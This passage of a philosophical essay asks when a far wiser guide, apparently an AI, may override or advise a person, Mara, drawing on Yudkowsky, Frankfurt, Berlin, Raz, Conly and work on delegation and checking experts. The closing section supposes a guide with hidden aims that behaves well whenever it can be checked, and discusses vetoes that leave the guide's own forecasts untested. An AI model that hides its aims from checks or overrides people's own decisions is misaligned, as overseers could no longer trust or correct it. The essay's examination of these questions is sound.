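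- *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, so that small differences in how it goes would lead to different wishes.
- *Muddle* is how far the extrapolated wishes contradict one another.

Mara's cycle would count as muddle if reflection didn't remove it.

The plan weighs how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Where the extrapolated wishes conflict and neither side clearly outweighs the other, the AI has no coherent wish to carry out and should leave the matter alone. He also wanted it to be easier for the extrapolation to prevent something than to bring it about. People's wiser selves should be able to stop them from doing what they will predictably regret, but should face a much higher standard before pushing them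 towards something they can't understand.

Conflict can persist even when every individual is coherent. If three people each hold one of Mara's three repaired rankings, two of them prefer the restaurant to nursing, two prefer nursing to the stall, and two prefer the stall to the restaurant. The group's majority preferences then form the cycle that each member's ranking avoids. More knowledge might lead the three to agree, but not if they disagree only because they care about different things.

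Yudkowsky's rule of doing nothing in such cases is reasonable, and the guide could apply it to a single person. If several of Mara's rankings survive reflection, the guide shouldn't enforce any of them in her name. Yudkowsky's preference for preventing actions over compelling them would also make the guide readier to veto than to command. But that preference wouldn't justify vetoing the restaurant, because the guide foresees that she will be glad she tried.

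The objections to ideal advisers carry over to Yudkowsky's plan, except for Enoch's. His argument targets the claim that informed desires make things good, which the plan doesn't need. Someone could favour the plan as a fair way to settle what a powerful machine should do, or because informed wishes are the best evidence we have of what is good. But Rosati's doubt gets worse with scale, because the people whose wishes the AI would act on have learned more than the actual people and have grown up together in a history that never happened.

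### Desires about desires

So far the conflict has been between desires on the same level. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), pointed out that people also have desires about their desires. Someone may want a cigarette (a first-order desire) and also want not to want it (a second-order desire). Frankfurt was most interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

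Frankfurt describes two drug addicts. Both crave the drug. The unwilling addict also wants to stop and hopes that this desire will win. When the craving wins, he takes the drug against what he himself wants, and he can say with some truth that a force other than his own moved him. The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins, so nobody can take his side in the struggle between them.

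This gives the guide a reason to treat some desires as more the person's own than others, which neither consistency nor strength could provide. Enoch uses it to compare two patients who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist who refuses on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. He may want to avoid the transfusion just as strongly as she does, but she endorses her desire and thinks of it as part of who she is, while he regards his fear as something to overcome. Enoch isn't sure whether doctors may override either patient, but he is sure that overriding her would be worse, because it would be an assault on her self.

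A well-known difficulty with the hierarchy is that a second-order desire is still a desire, so one can fairly ask what gives it the authority to represent the person. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question. Frankfurt later ended the series with a decisive commitment, by which a person makes a desire her own. Enoch doubts that this quite works, but thinks he can avoid the problem. For his purposes, a commitment is deep because it belongs to a harmonious system of desires at different levels, whichever level has the final authority.

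A second-order desire can also be worse than the desire it opposes. A man raised to be ashamed of resting may want not to want a holiday, and a guide that always sided with his second-order desire would keep him working. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses preferences that adapt to what is available, like those of the fox who stops wanting grapes he can't reach. He argues that when injustice has shaped such preferences, choices based on them are less autonomous, even if the person endorses them. So a guide has to know how Mara's deepest commitments were formed, as well as how deep they are, before it protects them.

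### Berlin's real self

Suppose the guide locks away the unwilling addict's drugs without asking him. It may seem to have restricted only his craving and not the man himself, because the craving conflicts with his deeper desires.

Isaiah Berlin gave the classic warning against this step in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He observed that people who value self-mastery often divide the person into a higher self, which is rational and wants what is truly good, and a lower self of impulses that needs discipline. They can then easily come to identify the higher self with something larger than the person, such as a church, nation or state. This lets rulers ignore what people actually want, and bully or even torture them, while claiming to act for their real selves.

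Berlin allowed that coercion can benefit people who are blind to their own good, and that it might even increase their liberty in the long run. He rejected the further claim that because the coercion is for their good, they have really willed it and so are not being coerced. He called this a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

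Much of Berlin's warning is about rulers who invent other people's real selves to suit themselves. A guide that has no interest of its own and knows a person's desires exactly wouldn't do that. The rest of his warning applies to any guide, because blocking a desire takes away an option the person had. The addict's craving is his own, however much he dislikes it, so blocking it restricts him even if it conflicts with his deeper desires. He may have reason to welcome the restriction, and the guide might be able to justify it, but only if it first admits that the restriction needs justifying.

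### Whose standard, and could she come to accept it?

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe tries to identify when an appeal to someone's true self makes interference easier to justify. He imagines two patients. The first is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood products. A physician gives them to him anyway during an operation, because society considers such beliefs mistaken. The second is Mr. R., a father of three who was paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident. A few days later, with full capacity to decide, he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the trauma has distorted his identity and the doctors should refuse.

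Both interferences override what the patient now values. The physician appeals to other people's values, which Ben-Moshe calls an external standard, while the intern appeals to Mr. R.'s own values, an internal standard. The internal standard can be a person's true self, meaning the stable values at the centre of her outlook, or her ideal self, meaning the person she would be with more imagination or more coherence. Evidence about the true self usually comes from the past, and evidence about the ideal self from the future.

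Ben-Moshe draws a second distinction to answer the objection that a person might have no more wish to live under her ideal self's values than under her neighbour's. He asks whether she could come to recognise the standard's authority by deliberating from where she now stands. If she could, the interference is internal in this sense too. If she could only get there through a blow to the head or some non-rational conversion, it is external, and a paternalist should be much more cautious. He thinks paternalism is easiest to justify when it is internal in both senses.

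Ben-Moshe also argues that such paternalism doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories. It looks strong because it overrides a person's present ends, but it has the appeal of weak paternalism because it respects her deeper ends. It also looks hard, since it overrides competent people, but he suggests widening soft paternalism to include it because it protects people from choices that aren't fully their own. Like the appeal to hypothetical consent at Mill's bridge, this wider definition risks letting a far wiser guide call almost anything it does soft.

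Ben-Moshe's second distinction limits how much the guide may restrict Mara. If she could come to agree by deliberating, the guide can start a conversation with her and needs to restrict her only while it lasts. Ben-Moshe accepts that if Mr. R. talks his situation over for a long time and still prefers to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values. A guide could similarly delay the signing of Mara's lease for a month, but would then have to let her sign.

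Foresight makes the test harder to apply fairly. A guide that can predict the effect of every argument could probably find a series of them that would lead Mara to accept any of several ideal selves. The fact that she could reach a conclusion by deliberating is reassuring only if the guide hasn't chosen the arguments that lead her there. The guide also can't always find out which self is the true one. Mr. R. spoke to his wife before he knew what paralysis was like, and his new view may be a distortion or may reflect something he has learned. Ben-Moshe admits that core values can change and that people may have none that settle the decision at hand. In such a case, no amount of psychological knowledge will show that the older view is the truer one.

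### Conly's case for coercion

Sarah Conly is much less worried about restricting people. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she recommends banning cigarettes and trans fats, shrinking restaurant portions, requiring people to save more and limiting their debts. She wants these laws to serve people's own ends. If a man is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, and he refuses to believe a warning, a bystander should grab his arm. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are essentially like this. Drawing on psychology and behavioural economics, she argues that people reason badly about means in predictable ways, and that telling them so doesn't help much. Around 20% of American adults were still smoking when she wrote, and she thought most of them probably wished they weren't.

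In a post on the Cambridge Blog, she argues that respect for people, usually invoked against paternalism, can support it. If someone's goals include health and solvency, it is hard to see how we respect them by letting them make choices that put both out of reach.

Conly also denies that a sharp line separates informed from uninformed choices. A motorcyclist may know the accident figures and still fail to appreciate them. She would therefore not agree that Mara is informed just because the guide has told her everything words can convey. Conly proposes instead to weigh a restriction's benefits against its harms, including the psychological burden of interference, and to accept the restriction if it gives people more than it takes away.

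The argument is convincing about antifreeze because drinking it would serve none of the man's goals. Smokers, however, want to be healthy, and many also want the pleasure of smoking, so a ban serves their goals only if they rank health higher. To correct someone's means, the guide needs a ranking of her ends. Mara wants security and she wants to have tried. If she hasn't ranked these goals, a guide that forbids the restaurant for the sake of her own goals has ranked them for her.

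One of Conly's safeguards also doesn't apply to the guide. Against fears of autocracy, she argues that everyone shares these weaknesses in reasoning, so they don't justify giving one group power over the rest, and paternalistic laws should come from a democratically elected government. The guide doesn't share the weaknesses, so this reason for keeping coercion under the control of equals wouldn't hold, even though Conly's argument for coercion would apply to the guide with unusual force.

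### Non-alienation and sovereignty

The word "autonomy" covers two things, so Conly and Berlin may only seem to disagree about it. One is living by reasons and motives that are one's own, which is mostly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines autonomy. The other is having other people respect one's decisions. Enoch calls the first non-alienation and the second sovereignty. A person has non-alienation in some matter to the extent that her deep commitments determine what happens, and sovereignty if she has the last word.

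He illustrates the difference with an example. His daughter, worried about his health, sometimes keeps the salt from him at dinner. He understands the risk and asks for the salt anyway. If she still refuses, she fails to respect his autonomy because the decision is his to make, even though none of his deep commitments involve salt.

His patients can be sorted in the same way:

| Case | Non-alienation | Sovereignty |
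|---|---|---|
| Doctors give the Christian Scientist blood against her will | Reduced | Reduced |
| Doctors give the needle-anxious patient blood against his will | Little or no loss | Reduced |
| The daughter withholds the salt | Unaffected | Reduced |
| A weak-willed Christian Scientist asks for blood and gets it | Reduced | Preserved |

Enoch thinks the doctors clearly should treat the man in the last row, possibly because of his sovereignty and possibly for other reasons, such as the value of his life.

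The two kinds of autonomy usually go together, but a restriction can increase the first while reducing the second. A guide that locks up an unwilling addict's drugs may bring his life closer to his own deep commitments, but it also takes the final decision away from him. This is why both sides in the argument about real selves can claim to be defending autonomy.

Overriding a person's decision takes away from her sovereignty, however much we know about her. Enoch gives the example of a composer who has apparently written a wrong note. If she isn't there, correcting it may respect her sovereignty, because it carries out what she decided. If she is there and insists that the note is right, we might still change it out of loyalty to her deeper musical commitments, but we wouldn't be respecting her sovereignty.

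Intimacy may not make the guide's paternalism less objectionable either. Enoch finds it less objectionable for his wife to hide sweets from him than for a distant colleague to, and the guide knows people at least as well as their spouses do. But in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, Bengtson and Midtgaard reject the common view that intimacy makes paternalism less wrong, including the version that appeals to non-alienation. They suggest that people might object more if a partner signed them up for a gym than if a doctor did.

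Permission would help. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems meant to help people flourish. They distinguish a system that users authorise to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals from one that defines or enforces those goals for them. The goals could be identical in both cases, but in the first the users decided that the system should pursue them.

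How much the loss of sovereignty matters depends on a question that Enoch leaves open. Perhaps non-alienation is what fundamentally matters, and sovereignty is valuable only because people with the last word usually live by their own commitments. If so, that reason for valuing sovereignty doesn't apply with the guide, which could serve a person's commitments better than she could herself. Or sovereignty may matter independently, in which case its value doesn't depend on how accurate the guide is. Enoch's examples favour the second view in at least some areas. He thinks that nothing about what a person would have wanted can outweigh an actual refusal of sex. A dispute over salt is much less serious. Mara's choice of work is somewhere in between, and is close to the sort of decision he mentions when explaining why it is good to be the author of one's own life.

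The effect of a veto on Mara depends on how she regards her own desires. If she wholeheartedly wants to have tried, as years of night shifts suggest, stopping her would reduce both kinds of autonomy. But suppose the plan comes from an old rivalry with her brother, which she is ashamed of, and she cares most about nursing. Stopping her would then bring her life closer to her own commitments, and the guide would have to show that this justified overruling her. If she is caught in the cycle with the food stall, and no amount of reflection would break it, no settled commitment favours one option over the others. A veto would then take the last word away from her without any gain in non-alienation.

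## When it is rational to let a wiser being decide

A veto takes the final decision away from Mara, but she could also give it up voluntarily. Suppose she knows how wise the guide is, leaving aside for now how she could find out. Would it be rational for her to do what it tells her even when she disagrees?

### Raz's service conception of authority

Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer is the service conception, on which an authority is legitimate only if it helps the people under it to do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls this the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. It has four main parts:

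- Dependence thesis: an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the person it directs.
- Normal justification thesis: she would conform better to those reasons by trying to follow the directives than by not trying to.
- Independence condition: on the matter in question, it is better for her to conform to those reasons than to decide for herself.
- Pre-emption thesis: a directive replaces her own weighing of the reasons and isn't one more reason to weigh.

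Suppose Mara has decided to open the restaurant and asks the guide whether to rent the cheaper of two premises or the one on a busier street. The guide weighs the rent, the likely trade and her journey to work, and tells her to take the one on the busier street. These are her own reasons, so the directive satisfies the dependence thesis. It wouldn't if the guide had chosen the busier street to please the landlord. If Mara now sets the cheaper rent against the directive, she counts the rent twice, because the guide has already allowed for it. Pre-emption therefore follows naturally from dependence. She may still think about the rent and act on any reason that favours the busier street, but she shouldn't act on the reasons against it.

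Consent plays only a small part in this theory. As Kirby explains, Raz thinks it can legitimise an authority that only just falls short of the conditions, but not a bad one. Asking a foolish guide to rule her wouldn't make it rational for Mara to obey. Raz also thinks she can obey a good guide without giving up her reason, since she uses her own judgement to decide whom to follow, just as she does to decide when to use a calculator. It is a further question whether meeting the conditions also gives the guide a right to rule her. Some critics think that political authority also needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, and Raz replies to them.

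Under the independence condition, we shouldn't leave every decision to whoever knows best. Raz describes autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world", because they make some things valuable for themselves by taking up projects, commitments and relationships. If Mara opens the restaurant, its success will matter to her in a way that it doesn't yet. The guide has to work from reasons that already apply to her, but some of the relevant reasons won't exist until she has chosen. The condition therefore seems to allow her to delegate the choice of premises, but perhaps not the decision whether to open a restaurant at all.

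It is less clear how far the exemption extends. Raz treats autonomy as one aspect of a good life, which other reasons can outweigh, but the condition doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Mara might have good reason to decide for herself when only her savings are at stake, and less reason if a mistake would leave her homeless.

### Following the guide when you disagree

Pre-emption is probably the hardest part of the theory to accept. Martin (2021) sees a permanent tension between it and the normal justification thesis. One way to understand the tension is that, under the thesis, Mara's obedience depends on whether she does better by obeying. That seems to give her a reason to check each directive, but under pre-emption she may not act on what she finds.

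Some arithmetic helps here. Even a guide with perfect foresight could apply the wrong standard, so let it make mistakes. In a series of yes-or-no choices, suppose the guide is right 95% of the time and Mara 70%, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 choices they would do about this well:

| | Guide right | Guide wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mara right | 665 | 35 |
| Mara wrong | 285 | 15 |

Mara and the guide disagree 320 times, and the guide is right in 285 of these cases, or 89%. If Mara overrides it whenever they disagree, she ends up with her own answer every time, and her accuracy falls from 95% to 70%. Overriding it in a random half of the disagreements still lowers her accuracy to 82.5%. This is a version of the track-record argument for pre-emption. It also eases the tension, because Mara can apply the normal justification thesis to her general policy. Checking every directive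 and obeying only when convinced does much worse than a policy of obeying.

Mara's opinion is still useful, because the guide is right 97.8% of the time when she agrees with it and 89% of the time when she disagrees. Suppose an operation is worth having only if the diagnosis is at least 90% certain. She should then have the operation if she had reached the guide's diagnosis herself, but not if she had reached the opposite one. So she has reason to weigh her own judgement unless the guide has already taken it into account. A good guide would ask what she thought before telling her what to do.

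The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If each of the 35 mistakes that Mara could have corrected were more than about eight times as bad as each of the 285 that the guide spares her, she would do better to override it every time.

Mara could do better than always obeying the guide if she can recognise some of its errors. Sometimes a mistake is obvious without redoing the reasoning, as when the guide recommends a walnut cake for a friend who she knows is allergic to nuts. If she overrides the guide in 30 of the 1,000 choices and is right in 20 of them, her accuracy rises to 96%. If she catches the same 20 errors but overrides it 80 times, her accuracy falls to 91%.

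Overriding the guide helps her only in kinds of disagreement where she is right more than half the time. Across all their disagreements she is right only 11% of the time, so any sign she relies on to decide when to override must be more than eight times as common when the guide is wrong as when it is right. Feeling sure is unlikely to be such a sign, because people often feel sure when they are wrong. Catching every error she could correct would raise her accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points, to 98.5%, whereas overriding the guide at every disagreement would lower it by 25 points.

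She may also know a whole subject better than the guide does. If she is right 97% of the time about which of her colleagues could work together, she should make her own hiring decisions, however good the guide's record on leases is.

### Total trust

Most decisions aren't yes-or-no questions with a fixed record of success. The guide may have only probabilities to offer, and the stakes may vary. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes a general test, on which someone defers to an expert if she would rather have any decision made using the expert's probabilities than her own. The paper compares this to giving the expert power of attorney.

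An older idea, which philosophers call Reflection, is that deferring to an expert means adopting the expert's probabilities once you learn them. Dorst and colleagues reject it as a general theory because it fails for experts who aren't certain that their own opinions are the ones to trust. If Mara learns that the guide's opinions are the expert ones, she knows something the guide isn't certain of, so she can't just copy the guide's probabilities.

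They show that their test is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. Mara totally trusts the guide if, for any quantity X and any number *t*, learning that the guide's estimate of X is at least *t* would make her own estimate at least *t*. In symbols, with E<sub>M</sub> for her estimate and E<sub>G</sub> for the guide's:

E<sub>M</sub>(X | E<sub>G</sub>(X) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

Suppose the guide chooses between two options for Mara. Total trust implies that if she learned that the guide rated one option at least as highly as the other, she would too. She therefore expects the option it picks to be at least as good as the one it rejects. Now suppose that total trust fails. If Mara learned that the guide estimated the restaurant's profits at $50,000 or more, she would still expect only $40,000. If the choice is between the profits and a sure sum just under $50,000, the guide will take the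 profits when its estimate is $50,000 or more. Mara expects the profits to be worth less than the sure sum in those cases, so she would rather take the sure sum every time than let the guide choose.

Dorst and colleagues also prove that total trust is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

Total trust is surprisingly demanding. Mara could trust the guide's probabilities about every proposition and still not want it to choose for her. Here are numbers that Dorst and colleagues use to prove this, applied to the restaurant, with payoffs in thousands of dollars:

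| | Restaurant thrives | Gets by | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's probabilities | 17% | 56% | 27% |
| Guide's, if it will thrive | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Guide's, if it will get by | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Guide's, if it will fail | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Payoff | +29 | −3 | −13 |

This guide is uncertain, and its probabilities depend on which outcome is coming. If Mara learned that it was at least a given percentage confident of something, she would be at least that confident too. But the guide would open the restaurant in all three cases, expecting to gain $6,900, $300 or $600. Mara expects to lose $260 by opening it, so she would rather turn the restaurant down than let the guide decide.

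Total trust requires less than copying in another way. *Local Trust* gives the example of Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% sure of something. But you should still let her decide for you if you must choose before hearing what she thinks. Suppose half of the guide's forecasts are "75%" and come true 70% of the time, and the other half are "90%" and come true 95% of the time. A ticket costs $80 and pays $100 if the event happens. The guide buys only after a forecast of 90%, and gains an average of $7.50 over all the forecasts. Mara knows only that the events happen 82.5% of the time, so she always buys and gains an average of $2.50.

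In this example, though, Mara would do better still by hearing the forecast and correcting it. If the ticket cost $72, the guide would buy it after forecasting a 75% chance, but Mara wouldn't, because she would know the real chance was 70%. Total trust concerns only the choice between letting the guide decide and deciding without knowing what it thinks, so it gives her no reason to hand over a decision when she could ask for advice.

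### When delegation beats advice

Economists have found such a reason, which is that an adviser may shade its advice. The guide has no selfish interests, but it may still want something slightly different from what Mara wants, for example because it gives more weight to her security than she does. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model how much an informed adviser can convey in this situation. (This Sobel is an economist, not the critic of ideal advisers.)

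Suppose Mara has to decide how large a cash reserve to keep when she opens. By her own values, the right reserve is θ, in units of $100,000. The guide knows θ, but to her, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If she keeps a reserve of *a*, her loss is the square of her error, (*a* − θ)². The guide would like her to keep θ + *b*, where *b* is the difference between its aims and hers. Let *b* be 0.1, or $10,000.

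If she decides alone, her best choice is the middle of the range, ½. Her average loss is then the variance of θ, 1/12, or about 0.083. If she delegates, the guide chooses θ + *b* and she loses *b*², or 0.01, every time.

If the guide only advised Mara and she took its figure at face value, it would name one that was 0.1 too high. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would raise its figure further. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the adviser in effect reveals only which of several intervals θ lies in.

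*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through the case where *b* is 0.1. The most informative advice has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and Mara sets the reserve at the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. The guide has no reason to mislead her, because it prefers the lower reserve when θ is below 0.3 and the higher one when θ is above 0.3. At 0.3 it wants a reserve of 0.4, halfway between the two. Her average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 37/1200, or about 0.031.

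With two messages, the intervals have lengths ½ − 2*b* and ½ + 2*b*, and the average loss is 1/48 + *b*², which is always 1/48 more than the loss from delegation. When *b* is smaller, the guide can credibly use more messages, but delegation still does better. When *b* reaches ¼, the lower interval has zero length and the guide can't tell her anything useful.

| Difference in aims (*b*) | Alone | Best advice | Delegation | Delegation with a cap |
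|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a decision-maker prefers delegation to communication as long as the difference in aims isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. In Mara's case, delegating beats deciding alone until *b* reaches about 0.289, the standard deviation of θ. At 0.3 she should decide for herself. She should also decide for herself at 0.1 if she already knows θ to within a range of 0.3, because her average loss is then 0.0075, compared with 0.01 if she delegates. So even a small difference in aims can be a reason not to delegate matters she understands well.

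The last column shows that Mara does better by capping the guide's choice than by delegating without limits. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) traces the study of how to design rules for delegated decisions to Bengt Holmström's work in the 1980s. If Mara lets the guide pick any reserve up to 1 − *b*, her average loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. At a difference of 0.3, the cap is $70,000 and her loss is 0.054, well below her loss if she decides alone. The cap works because the guide always errs in the same direction, which Mara has to know.

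Delegation also requires her to leave the guide's decisions alone. If it sets the reserve at 0.6, she can work out that θ is 0.5 and will want to lower the reserve. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that in this kind of model any misalignment makes the decision-maker want to override the recommendation. A guide that expected this would choose differently, and she could no longer infer θ from its choice. Pre-emption would solve the problem if she could stick to it. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme, presumably because the adviser then proposes what she will accept.

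Mara could try to improve the advice instead, but the gains are modest. Blume and colleagues show that occasional errors in the guide's messages can help, because they make her response to a low message more moderate and so closer to what the guide wants. With *b* at 0.1 and a 1 in 126 chance of error, her average loss falls from 0.031 to 0.030, still three times the loss from delegation. Learning more about the decision herself may even backfire, because a decision-maker's own information can make the expert's advice less informative, as Moreno de Barreda (2010) finds in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*.

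All of this assumes that the guide would rather get its way than be candid. If it cared enough about honesty to tell Mara the exact value of θ, and she knew this, she would have no loss, and advice would beat delegation at any difference in aims. The model's case for delegation is therefore strongest when the guide is wise but slightly manipulative, which is an undesirable trait in someone being given power. Mara has a better reason to delegate, even to an honest guide, if she would misuse good advice, as Conly thinks people often do. If their aims differ by 0.1, she should delegate when her mistakes in applying the advice would cause an average loss of more than 0.01.

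### The value of choosing

Only outcomes matter in all three analyses. The reserve model measures how far Mara's reserve is from the right one, whoever chose it. The disagreement calculation counts right answers regardless of who gives them, and Dorst and colleagues give each option a value that depends only on what the world is like.

One could add a loss, *c*, for not making the choice oneself. At a difference of 0.1, Mara then loses 0.01 + *c* by delegating and 0.031 by taking advice, which leaves the choice with her. She should take advice if *c* is more than 1/48. This is a quarter of what she loses by deciding with no information, so she doesn't have to care very much about choosing for herself to prefer advice.

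Telling the guide to take this into account wouldn't help. If Mara wants a restaurant that she decided to open, the guide can't select that for her, because any restaurant it selects is one that it decided she should open. Giving the guide power of attorney changes which options are available as well as who picks among them.

Assigning a value to choosing may also misdescribe what Mara would lose. People who believe in sovereignty deny that a good enough result can outweigh a person's claim to the last word. Raz's independence condition is closer to this view because it can exempt a matter from authority even when obedience would produce better decisions, but he still allows other reasons to outweigh autonomy. This disagreement matters a great deal for the decision to open the restaurant, because part of what Mara wants is to be the one who tried. It hardly matters for the cash reserve, since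 she probably doesn't mind who works out the figure.

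## How a less wise person could check the being's wisdom

The arithmetic about deference relied on Mara knowing that the guide is right 95% of the time. She would have to find this out using her own judgement, which is right only 70% of the time, and an impostor would also claim to be right 95% of the time.

### The doctor and the pretender

Plato discusses this problem in the *Charmides* (170–171), where Socrates and Critias are trying to define temperance. Critias proposes that it is knowledge of knowledge, which would let a temperate person tell who knows something and who only thinks he does. Socrates asks how such a person could tell a doctor from someone pretending to be one. Talking to them about knowledge in general would not help, because a doctor's knowledge is of health and disease. The temperate person would have to question them about those and judge whether their answers were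 true and their treatments right, which only a doctor could do. Socrates concludes that only people who practise a craft can recognise others who practise it.

If he is right, nobody can recognise the guide's wisdom, because nobody else is as wise. But patients who can't judge a treatment can often tell whether they have got better. To check the guide, Mara similarly needs a result that is easier to recognise than to produce.

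### Five sources of evidence about experts

When experts disagree, a novice can try to settle the question herself or try to work out which expert is more reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls the first approach extremely unpromising, since experts have the advantage of their training. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes the second approach and lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use:

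- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Novices usually can't assess an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point her rival makes, and the rival never rebuts hers, she probably knows more. The guide has no rival expert to debate. It could out-argue any human on either side of most questions, so winning would show only that it is clever. Mara could test this by asking it to argue for the restaurant on Monday and against it on Tuesday. If it convinces her both times, she should stop treating her conviction as evidence.

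Other people's agreement with the guide helps only if they are partly independent of it. Suppose Mara thinks a lump is as likely to be harmless as not, and the guide, which is right 95% of the time, tells her it is harmless. Her odds that it is harmless should rise to 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. If a friend who is right 70% of the time examines the lump independently and agrees, she should multiply the odds by 0.7/0.3, giving about 44 to 1. But if the friend goes along with the guide 80% of the time whether or not it is right, she should multiply by 0.8/0.8, which is 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, and any number of them would leave the odds at 19 to 1. The more people come to trust the guide, the fewer independent opinions there are to check it against. The guide may also have produced the approval of people it has already guided, which further weakens their praise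 as evidence.

According to Goldman, credentials also depend on agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. No human could examine the guide in everything it claims to know, but cardiologists could test its cardiology and engineers could test its bridge designs. Passing would show that the guide is at least as good as its examiners in those fields, but not that it is far wiser than they are, as it claims.

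Goldman illustrates bias with a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers could find this pattern because they knew who had paid for each report. Mara can similarly check whether the guide gains money or influence when people follow its advice. This tells her less than it would about a human expert, because a being so unlike her might have aims she wouldn't think to look for.

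Track records are the evidence least affected by the lack of a peer, and Goldman thinks they may be a novice's best source in any case. Scoring past answers requires knowing the right ones, which seems to raise Socrates's problem again, but Goldman replies that a question can be hard for a novice at one time and easy at another. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Many of the guide's forecasts can be checked in the same way, such as whether a restaurant will close, which Mara can't predict but can later see for herself.

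### What twenty correct forecasts prove

Suppose the guide makes twenty forecasts and all of them come true. To see what this tells Mara, we can compare how likely it would be under different assumptions about the guide:

| Assumptions compared | Chance of 20 correct under each | Odds in favour of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time, or 70% | 36% and 0.08% | About 450 to 1 |
| Right 99% of the time, or 95% | 82% and 36% | About 2.3 to 1 |
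| Right 95% of the time and benevolent, or right 95% of the time with other aims | 36% and 36% | 1 to 1 |

The evidence in the first row is strong. If Mara had thought it 100 times likelier that the guide was a 70% forecaster than a 95% one, she should now favour 95% by 4.5 to 1. Even if one of the twenty forecasts had been wrong, the evidence alone would favour 95% by about 55 to 1. Distinguishing an excellent forecaster from a nearly perfect one takes many more forecasts.

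These figures assume that the questions are hard enough for a 70% forecaster to get 30% of them wrong, that somebody wrote the forecasts down beforehand, and that Mara didn't choose the guide for its perfect record. If 1,000 forecasters who are right 70% of the time each make twenty forecasts, there is about a 55% chance that at least one of them gets all twenty right. If someone then introduced Mara to that forecaster, the perfect record would be very weak evidence of skill.

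The last row is more troubling because it assumes that a guide with other aims would have behaved so far just as a benevolent one would. Both guides would be equally likely to produce any record Mara has seen, so two thousand correct forecasts would leave her as uncertain about her guide's aims as twenty would.

Mara could learn something from the guide's advice if a benevolent guide and one with other aims would behave differently. Suppose a guide with other aims would give self-serving advice one time in twenty, and Mara would notice whenever it did. Twenty answers with no self-serving advice would then be 2.8 times as likely to come from a benevolent guide. She could secretly test a human adviser by asking a question on which he would think he could cheat her undetected. But a being that foresees consequences would also foresee being caught, so it could behave well whenever she was able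 to check.

Checking still has some value. It can expose a guide that is careless about hiding its aims. And if a guide has to behave well whenever Mara can check, she gets good advice on those occasions, whatever its reasons. So she has reason to keep checking, and to keep the stakes low where she can't. But some harms may never appear in a record of successes, as with the wearers in Scott Alexander's story *The Whispering Earring*, who all prosper.

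### Forecasts that a veto leaves untested

What Mara can check also depends on what the guide does with its forecasts. It made several about the restaurant, and no single course of events tests them all:

| Forecast | If she opens the restaurant | If the guide vetoes it |
|---|---|---|
| The restaurant will close within three years | Tested | Never tested |
| She will be glad she tried | Tested | Never tested |
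| If stopped, she will resent it for a year and then be content | Never tested | Tested |

A veto therefore prevents anyone from testing the forecast that was supposed to justify it. The only forecast that can still be tested is how Mara will feel about being stopped, and the guide can influence her feelings afterwards. An incompetent guide could veto a restaurant that would have succeeded and leave exactly the same evidence, because Mara could still be angry for a while and then settle down.

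More cases don't solve the problem. Suppose the guide considers 100 people's plans for restaurants, vetoes 60 that it expects to fail and allows the other 40, of which 36 succeed. It was right about 90% of the plans it allowed. But nobody knows how many of the vetoed plans would have failed, so its accuracy over all 100 could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. Banks face the same difficulty with loan applicants they turn down.

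One remedy is to lift some of the vetoes at random. If the guide had to let 6 of the 60 go ahead and all 6 restaurants closed, that result would be about 47 times as likely if the guide's vetoes were right 95% of the time as if they were right half the time. Someone other than the guide would have to make the random selection, because a guide that chose its own exceptions could pick the restaurants it was most certain would fail. The drawback is that six people would lose their savings partly so that others could learn from it, although all six wanted to take the risk.

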